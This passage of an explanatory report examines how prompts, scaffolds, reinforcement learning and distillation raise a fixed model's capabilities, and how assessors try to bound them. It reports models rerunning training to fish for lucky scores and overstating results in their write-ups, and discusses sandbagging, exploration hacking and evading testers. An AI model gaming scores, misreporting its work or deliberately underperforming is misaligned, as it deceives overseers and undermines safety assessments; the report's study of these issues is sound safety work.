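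The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model a way of working rather than new facts. The researchers marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 sample answers as correct, yet the model still improved. Careful selection mattered, since three simpler ways of picking 1,000 examples led to results about 30% worse on AIME on average. Training on the full pool of 59,000 was not much better than training on the chosen 1,000. The $14 figure leaves out most of the work, because the researchers had Gemini answer all 59,000 questions before filtering them.

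More data from a stronger teacher can raise the score further. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME.

### How developers moved compute to post-training

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers of most language models used to put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training as into post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use far more compute in reasoning training. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

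Epoch AI roughly estimates a tenfold gain from reasoning training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

Epoch AI uses this to explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to the larger GPT-4.5, but that would have required many more experiments and much more high-quality training data, and competitors were catching up.

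Epoch AI expected post-training to be cheap to scale up for only a short time. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would then cost as much as any other growth in training. The most advanced post-training may therefore be affordable only for large developers, but distillation lets others copy much of the result cheaply.

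Other developers got large gains without new base models. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. It also describes an open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pre-training stayed the same.

Grok 4.6, from August 2026, is a possible example. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 had, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Grok 4.5 wrote the new worked examples for fine-tuning. Scores rose from 54% to 65.9% on DeepSWE, a coding test, and from 15.7% to 26% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, but only from 66.7% to 69.9% on CursorBench. SpaceXAI does not state whether the two models share a base, so these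 figures cannot show how much further training can improve a single base model.

The supplemental run also blurs the definition of a base model. Many developers now add a stage called *mid-training*, which applies the pre-training method to a smaller, better dataset. A rule about base models would have to specify whether it applies to the model before or after that stage.

### Does training create ability or bring it out?

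Interconnects argues that post-training mostly amplifies useful behaviour the model learned in pre-training. On this view, R1-Zero could already reason before reinforcement learning, which made it do so more often. The rival view is that training can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved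 at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model's successful approaches more common, but some rarer ones, including the only ones that worked on certain problems, had almost disappeared.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have written similar ones. Distillation, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a teacher model can add new ways of reasoning, but that reinforcement learning, as developers then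 practised it, could not.

#### Changing one word in 25

Reinforcement learning may need to change only a small share of a model's token choices to produce most of its gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran a small base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, except that the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one, so it recovered about 90% of the gain.

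Just making the base model begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain from training. But inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places more than halved the base model's score. The same word had helped s1, which had already learned from examples how to use a pause to check its work. The benefit apparently depends on stopping to check at the right moments, which a simple rule does not capture.

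These results fit the view that most of the ability is already in the base model. They do not prove it, because a single changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. Only the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant.

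#### Evidence that training can add ability

Several replies argue that Yue and colleagues studied the wrong problems or too little training. Liu and colleagues trained for longer in *ProRL* (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

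Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the clearest test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pre-trained on, so they trained tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

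On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training improved the first attempt but added nothing with 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the models gained up to 42 points with 128 attempts if the training problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training. Training on problems that were much too hard worked far less well. A little prior exposure can also make a large difference. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to handle a type of story that made up 1% of pre-training, but not one that made up only 0.1% or was absent.

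Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve larger puzzles than they had trained on and use arrangements of steps they had not seen, so they had evidently learned to combine familiar steps in new ways.

Training on a hard problem teaches the model nothing when all of its attempts are wrong. R1-Zero saw each question only once or twice, with 16 attempts each time. If it had a 1% chance of solving a question per attempt, there was an 85% chance that all 16 would fail. It could still improve on that question indirectly, by learning from easier ones.

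Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to only about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues present this as a way past the limit that Yue and colleagues found, but the result is also consistent with that finding, because the new element was a teacher.

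Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a good way to reconcile these findings. The effect of training depends on what the model can do beforehand:

- If it sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution common.
- A model that can do every step but almost never puts them together may learn to combine them, but it often needs some worked examples first.
- When it cannot do some of the steps, somebody has to teach them before reinforcement learning is likely to help.

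In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could reliably carry out every step but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of fine-tuning on combined steps made large gains possible.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which problems people test. Standard mathematics and programming problems are common in pre-training data, so further training on them mostly brings out skills the model already has. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. On less familiar problems, further training can extend what a model does, within limits set by its existing skills. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from fairly short training runs, so it may understate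 what a frontier developer can achieve by spending as much on post-training as on pre-training.

### What this means for a ceiling set by the base model

If training only brings out existing ability, an assessor could estimate the ceiling in advance by letting the base model try each task many times. Suppose the imaginary model Heron solves 30% of its hacking exercises on the first attempt and 60% at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning could then raise its single-attempt score to at most 60%, or somewhat more if 256 attempts were too few to reveal everything it can do. Because 60% is above the danger threshold of 50%, a certificate based on the 30% score would be unsafe even if training created no new ability.

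A base model's score with many attempts would often be far too high as an estimate of its single-attempt score after further training. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained models' single-attempt scores stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. An assessor who used the many-attempt score as a forecast would reject many models that nobody knew how to improve that much.

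The method is also hard to apply to long tasks, because base models make poor agents (METR found that GPT-4's base version scored 5%) and hundreds of attempts at a task that takes hours would be expensive. A solution that appears once in a million attempts would not show up in any affordable test, but a developer might train the model to find it through a series of gradually harder tasks.

If training can create ability, the base model's results don't give a safe upper limit on what a further-trained model could do, however many attempts the base model gets. The base model still matters, because it determines which skills the training can combine and how much help the model needs. But the assessor would also have to consider how much further training people could afford, and on which tasks.

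Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a teacher model, is the strongest exception to the idea that a base model limits what further training can achieve. Both sides of the dispute agree that it can add ability. A model's potential therefore depends partly on what its teachers can do, and a cap on base models would limit the gains from distillation only if it also covered the teachers.

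### Who can do the training?

The developer can use every method. It has the base model, intermediate versions, private data and enough chips for long training runs, and it can build its own automatic graders. It can also repeat mid-training, as SpaceXAI did with its supplemental run.

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads training data and gets access to a modified model, but not to its weights. The provider chooses which methods and models to offer, and can inspect the data and test the result, so customers can do much less than the developer.

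Customers can also train another model on a closed model's output, which requires neither the closed model's weights nor a fine-tuning service. To build s1, researchers sent 59,000 questions to Gemini through Google's ordinary paid interface, saved the reasoning it returned, and trained another company's model on part of it. A provider can make this harder by hiding the reasoning or by watching for customers who request unusually large amounts of it.

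Anyone who has a model's published weights can use all the training methods described here, limited only by money, skill and data. At DeepSeek's prices, a training run like R1-Zero's would cost about as much as a house, and one like s1's would cost less than a restaurant meal once the data exists.

A model's published weights stay the same, but the models available to teach it improve. Someone who downloaded Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 2024 could not have trained it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, because R1 did not exist yet. A few months later they could, and training the same weights this way produced a much stronger model.

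## Do the gains add up, and how fast do they grow for a fixed model?

A user can combine a better prompt, new tools, a better scaffold, more computation and further training. If each of these five enhancements improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and the gains multiplied, the combination would be equivalent to increasing training compute about 3,000 times. Most real combinations probably fall far short of that, because enhancements often fix the same weakness and scores have a maximum.

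### Overlaps and ceilings

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 exercises, fails 25 because it loses track of long outputs, and fails 45 for unrelated reasons. A better memory alone would fix 20 of those 25 failures, raising the score to 50. A tool for searching old outputs alone would fix 15 of them, raising the score to 45. With both, the memory leaves five of the 25 failures, and if the tool fixes its usual 60% of those, it fixes three. The score is then 53, while adding the two separate gains would give 65.

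The shortfall looks worse in compute-equivalent terms. If ten times the training compute adds 20 points, the memory is equivalent to 10 times the compute and the tool to 5.6 times, which multiply to 56. Together they add 23 points, which is equivalent to only about 14 times the compute. Once the memory is in place, the tool contributes a factor of just 1.4. Had the tool instead rescued 15 of the 45 unrelated failures, the score would have reached 65 and the gains would have multiplied in full. An assessor can't tell from average scores which case applies and has to read the failures.

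ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds at every level of reasoning effort, so its results show the effect of changing the scaffold, of raising the reasoning effort, and of doing both.

| Scaffold | No reasoning effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.6% |

Extra effort alone added 27.5 points and the better scaffold alone added 61.5, but together they added only 63.4. The 100% ceiling on scores can explain all of this shortfall. Effort alone closed 42% of the gap to 100%, and the scaffold alone closed 95%. If each closed the same share of whatever gap the other left, the combined score would be 98.1%, very close to the actual result. The match may be partly luck, since low effort did worse than no effort in the Standard scaffold.

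Few other results allow this kind of check, because researchers usually change several things at once. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3 as sensitive to configuration, but OpenAI switched on the two settings together, so the published figures do not separate their effects. In March 2024 Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and simeon_c, who wrote the SaferAI forecast of future enhancements, listed how well enhancements combine as a priority for experiments. No study since then appears to have tested all the main kinds of enhancement on one model, both separately and together.

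Enhancements can also produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. If a model fails a task for two separate reasons, it will succeed only when both are fixed. For example, GPT-4 could make little use of METR's scaffold before fine-tuning. An assessor who tries enhancements one at a time and drops those that do nothing could therefore miss a combination that works.

### Who gains most?

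Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models had to answer questions about what characters in a story believe and want, taken from four existing tests. Each builder model received 195 questions with answers, and could run the weaker model on them and revise its scaffold as often as it liked. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. (The 195 seem to be part of the 3,900, but they are too few to affect the result much.)

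With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 49% to 91%, and it improved with every kind of scaffold builder the researchers tried. Gemini-3.5-flash started higher and gained less, partly because it had less room to improve and partly because of how the scaffolds worked. Much of the gain came from using ordinary code for reasoning the weaker model kept getting wrong, sending each type of question to its own procedure, and enforcing the answer format. Having the model reason for longer or answer more times contributed less. On one of the tests, BigToM, the best scaffolds reduced the questions to fixed rules, so the model's ability hardly mattered.

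Other enhancements favour strong models. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, gave two weaker models, Terra and Luna, scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for ARC-AGI-3, but the weaker models' scores did not improve. ARC-AGI-3 games require a player to work out unknown rules during play, and a scaffold written beforehand could not do that for them. AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets, and the larger AlphaCode models gained more from each tenfold increase in attempts.

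Weak models probably gain most from enhancements that do the work for them, and strong models from enhancements that give them more room to work. The first kind is the greater concern for an old certified model, because the models available to write its scaffolds keep improving. Qian and colleagues found that models wrote better scaffolds when they reasoned longer, and that the coding program they used made only a modest difference.

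Gains also carry over poorly from one area to another. A scaffold that recognises four tests and has a procedure for each offers little help with a fifth. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a program can easily check the answers. It cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update included a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people at it. A certificate for biology should not rely on how much a scaffold helped with coding, because that could overstate or understate the gain in biology.

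### Estimates of yearly growth

The most quoted figure is Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training enhancements are equivalent to tripling training compute every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take it from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They estimate that the physical compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, and that better training algorithms add the equivalent of another threefold increase. Together these are equivalent to training compute growing more than 10 times a year, or more than 30 times with post-training enhancements.

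On those figures, a year of new enhancements equals slightly less than four months of overall progress, since log 3 / log 30 is about a third. A fixed model given every new enhancement would still fall about eight months further behind the frontier each year.

The threefold figure is weak evidence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it cautiously, at one point calling it "purported". They also note that nearly all the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey date from 2022 and 2023, which is too short a period to show much of a trend. Lifland and colleagues tried to turn that survey into a forecast and described their results as very rough. They mainly concluded that the data were insufficient, and they wanted experiments that measured dangerous capabilities directly instead of converting everything into compute.

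Even if the figure is right, it describes how quickly the best developers get better at improving their latest models. Someone with one fixed set of weights may see slower gains, because the model may already include some of the methods and others may work only on a newer base. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that compute and better methods complement each other, so gains from one can't be extrapolated over many orders of magnitude while the other stays fixed. A fixed model's pre-training never improves, so its gains should eventually slow, though a new discovery such as reasoning training can restart them.

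The figure can also be too low, because it is an average over many uses and a group that wants one narrow capability can pick the enhancement that helps that capability most.

### How many months of new models is an enhancement worth?

METR's time horizons give a more intuitive comparison. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year. An enhancement that multiplies a model's horizon by m is then worth

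3.6 × log2(m) months

of new models. Doubling the horizon is worth 3.6 months, and a tenfold increase is worth a year.

In AISI's cyber tests, a token budget 20 times larger lengthened one recent model's horizon about sixfold, which is equivalent to about nine months of progress. The figure would be about ten months if horizons doubled every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. This conversion is loose because AISI used its own tasks and an 80% success rate, and cyber skills may improve at a different pace. In a separate comparison, METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and METR's own simple scaffold, so the commercial product added roughly zero months on those tasks.

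Errors in the human task times should not affect the doubling time much, since it barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

An enhancement's value in months also depends on how quickly new models arrive. If horizons doubled only every seven months, AISI's sixfold gain would be worth a year and a half of progress from new models. During a pause in training new models, enhancements could be the main source of progress, even if their gains grew no faster than before.

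### Old models retested with new methods

The most direct way to measure how fast the gains grow for a fixed model would be to retest its release version every year with the best methods available. No one appears to have done this over several years, but some shorter comparisons exist.

The most dramatic example is GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The model came out in July 2026 and scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, then 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. By November, according to Lehmann and Vahdati, Sol had reached 100% with Tycho and 99.86% with Retrodict, two scaffolds that people had developed for these games. Retrodict cost about $26 per game. Sol's successor, Astra, scored 99.9% at best with a much simpler scaffold, though on a different set of games. With enough human effort, the older model could roughly match the newer one on this kind of puzzle.

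This is a favourable case for enhancement. Tycho's developers used the full public set to choose between versions of their system, so the 100% comes partly from fitting the scaffold to those games. The public games may also have been in some models' training data.

Other retests vary widely. In March 2024, METR's improvements to a nine-month-old version of GPT-4 produced a gain that could be due to chance, while the s1 training, combined with forced longer reasoning, roughly doubled a 2024 Qwen model's score on competition mathematics. Sol gained a memory and Qwen gained the ability to reason at length, whereas GPT-4 already had a usable scaffold and METR found nothing comparable to add. This suggests that a fixed model improves in occasional jumps separated by long flat periods, in which case a steady 3x a year would be a poor guide to any particular year.

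### The argument over a hidden reserve

Researchers disagree about whether existing models have a large reserve of ability that nobody has yet brought out, often called an *elicitation overhang*.

Those who believe models have a large reserve of untapped capability point out that companies rush to build the next model instead of studying the last one. When GPT-3 came out, people knew little of what it could do, and they kept discovering uses and techniques for years. Reasoning training later showed that base models had been capable of much more than their developers had drawn out. Three years ago, nobody could have named most of today's techniques, so it proves little if a sceptic cannot name a task that today's models could do with better methods. An assessor who declares a model safe is in effect assuming that no engineer who works on it later will be better at drawing out its capabilities.

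Untapped capability may be largest where developers have little reason to look for it. They put far more work into coding, which earns them a lot of money, than into controlling a graphical browser or running a small business. When Anthropic let Claude run a shop, the company thought many of the model's mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding.

Sceptics reply that developers now spend huge amounts on reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of the easily reached capabilities, at least on the kinds of task used in training. They also doubt that a better prompt or scaffold would help much when models fail in ways that look like a lack of intelligence, such as on difficult bugs in unfamiliar code. Some accept that enormous inference budgets could deliver capabilities six to twelve months early, but at a cost few would pay.

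They also offer a way to estimate the reserve, which is to assume that with enough work the model could do as well on messier tasks as it does on tasks where it had heavy training. This estimate is useful to assessors, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. It could miss an unusual skill that the training tasks never required, and it would fail if the model deliberately held back on the tasks used for comparison.

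The dispute is easier to settle if we ask whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's by using the best methods available. At METR's doubling rate, their time horizons would need to be about 3, 10 and 32 times as long, respectively. AISI got a factor of six from token budgets alone, so someone willing to pay could probably close a six-month gap. A factor of 32 is far beyond anything researchers have shown for fixed weights on broad sets of tasks. The sceptics therefore seem right about general ability on well-trained tasks. But the result for Sol shows that untapped ability can be very large on narrow or neglected tasks. Many dangerous capabilities are narrow, and hopefully developers neglect them in training.

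### Can AI find the enhancements itself?

So far, humans have done most of the work of finding enhancements, which limits how many are found and how many old models get attention. If AI systems could do this work, even a neglected model might improve quickly.

Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models could improve their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. Each model began with an almost empty project, wrote a scaffold for itself, and used it to play five games. It could then revise the scaffold twice, using the scores and records of play, without human help. The study covered nine combinations of model and effort setting, with three independent attempts at each. Running all three versions of the 27 scaffolds on 25 games took 2,025 runs, and the whole experiment cost more than $18,000.

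The revisions raised the average score on the five practice games by 8.42 points. On the 20 games the models had not practiced on, the gain was only 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero. Fifteen of the 27 scaffolds improved on those games and 12 got worse. Some large changes persisted when the researchers repeated the runs for selected scaffolds, with one still showing a gain of about 31 points and another a loss of about 17.

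Part of the trouble was that the models never kept an earlier version, though they could have, and even the smallest revision changed 84 lines of code. Choosing whichever version had scored best on the practice games would have raised the average gain to 4.53 points, with an interval that excludes zero. Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but a competent engineer would do something similar. They also cite a study in which improvements did carry over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds with strict rules for accepting changes, so two revisions may be too few.

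Human-guided scaffolds still did much better than those Claude Opus 5 wrote for itself. Opus 5's scaffolds averaged 39.95% on the unseen games after two revisions, while Tycho, a human-guided scaffold, reached 100% with the same model and effort setting. The human-guided scaffolds kept a complete record of each game, whereas Opus 5's relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game. The scaffolds Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6% and 97.6%, but Astra needed little help from a scaffold.

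Qian and colleagues achieved a much larger gain, but on an easier problem. Their builders could check each change against labelled answers, and the final test used the same types of question as the examples. An attacker with a narrow goal and a reliable way to check success would be closer to that situation than to Lehmann and Vahdati's.

#### Inventing training methods

AI systems can already carry out some known kinds of further training, though inventing a new method is harder. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model from a fairly underspecified prompt.

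In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO too recently for it to be in the training data of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

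On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and removed improvements that broke the spirit of the task, 15% of SDPO's gain remained, apparently from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models had rerun nearly identical training to get lucky scores, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

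The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several poor results. This was only one task, though, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on it than models would have a year earlier.

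*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a broader test with more favourable results, compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with 2.3 times less experimental compute (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Measured by compute saved, frontier models' performance has doubled every three months since December 2025, but measured by final score it still doubles only every 14.6 months. Because *TasteVal* supplies the research problems, it does not test whether a model can find promising ones.

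#### Faster progress inside the companies

AI can speed up the search for enhancements by helping human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

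The assessment covers overall progress, including new base models, so it does not show that enhancements for existing models are arriving twice as fast. If they were, Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold yearly gain would rise to ninefold, and a safety margin based on the older figure would last half as long.

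## How do assessors, companies and laws allow for later gains?

Assessors can allow for later gains by trying hard to bring out everything the model can already do, leaving a safety margin below the dangerous level, testing again when something changes, and watching how people use the system. They need all four because they cannot test with a method that does not exist yet, later gains eventually exceed the margin, and a retest happens only if someone notices that it is due.

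### Eliciting as much as possible

METR (2024) published guidelines for measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the assessor do all of that work. The assessor first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, gives it the best scaffold available, and picks whichever version scores highest. The assessor then studies the model's failures on practice tasks before running the final test on different ones. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

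- A *spurious* failure has a cheap fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. The assessor corrects these failures even in the final test, or counts the attempt as a success.
- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. The assessor tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand in the final test.
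- With a *trade-off*, a fix that helps on one task may do harm on others. A model might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for instance. The assessor can correct such failures in the final test, or work on them beforehand and let the rest stand.

The imaginary model Heron failed 140 of its 200 exercises in January, 16 of them because the scaffold lost long outputs. An assessor who read all 140 records would have classed those 16 failures as spurious and reported a pass rate of 38% instead of 30%.

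Developers who test their own models usually benefit from a low score, so METR also wants someone to check the assessor's choices. If the score falls significantly after the assessor excludes or repeats some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. The assessor must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that any safety margin is large enough. METR suggests testing these declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what the model later did.

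METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, or confirmed that the different kinds of failure behave as expected. Which failures count as spurious and which as real can also change as tools improve. METR's examples of real failures include trouble using information from earlier in a task, and trouble compressing the history of a long task to fit the context window. In 2026 OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings that address much the same problems. An assessor who followed the guidelines in 2024 could have recorded such failures as real, and a later tool would have made the result obsolete.

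Good elicitation also takes time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, about ten days of access was too short to set a confident upper limit on the model's abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The 2026 American scheme allows the government up to 30 days, which is better but still short if each round of fixes reveals new problems.

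### When does elicitation give an upper limit?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two reasons why a model might do more in use than in a test. People might get more out of it than the testers did, or the model might behave differently.

To guard against the first, a developer uses a team of testers to stand in for attackers. The result is a sound upper limit if the team is more capable than the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each would probably be more skilled. But this comparison works only for a fixed model in fixed conditions. No team can stand in for the whole machine-learning community over several years, which is roughly what a model with published weights will face. If the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as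 methods improve.

The second problem includes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Redwood Research describes some signs of this. A model that sandbagged on only a few tasks would have an odd pattern of results, such as failing easy problems while solving harder ones of the same kind. If it sandbagged on many tasks, ordinary training would probably remove the behavior. These signs are less useful for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as a model's skill at manipulating its own internal activity to fool a monitor.

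Redwood Research thought models of the time could barely reason about deceiving testers and probably could not do so reliably. That is less reassuring now that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A developer that cannot rule out sandbagging can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This gives a reliable upper limit on the model's capability only if the training draws out the ability the model already has, which depends on several assumptions.

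The training tasks must include the situations in which the model holds back. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the test tasks, the training may never affect that behaviour.

The training must also reward better performance. People who write example answers may not know what the model's best work would look like. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to imitate the experts might do worse than it could. Human markers may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar but effective approach.

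Finally, reinforcement learning can't reward a strategy that the model never tries. The model might miss a good strategy by bad luck, or it might avoid one on purpose. Researchers call deliberate avoidance *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it did. That seems right for strategies people already know, but it doesn't help much with ones they haven't thought of.

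Assessors can test their elicitation methods on "password-locked" models, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A method passes if it recovers the hidden ability without the password. This is a useful check, but a weakness that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself, and assessors can practise only on abilities that someone has already observed.

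### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Developers of other open models had estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

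*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

They compared the copies with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards.

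In biology, fine-tuning substantially raised scores on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

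In cybersecurity, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and no version beat o3. Other ways of eliciting more ability added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, so a small amount of extra training on hacking could do little to fix these weaknesses. As in METR's experiments with GPT-4, the gains were small once competent training had removed the main obstacles.

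OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, but it does not show how far the model was from being dangerous. Scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High level. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which it launched three months after o3, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below that level.

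Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the existing danger. However, they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that further pre-training might have brought out more capability. They also warn that a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

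The test also used the methods of 2025, whereas the weights are permanent and the models available to teach them keep improving.

### How large a margin?

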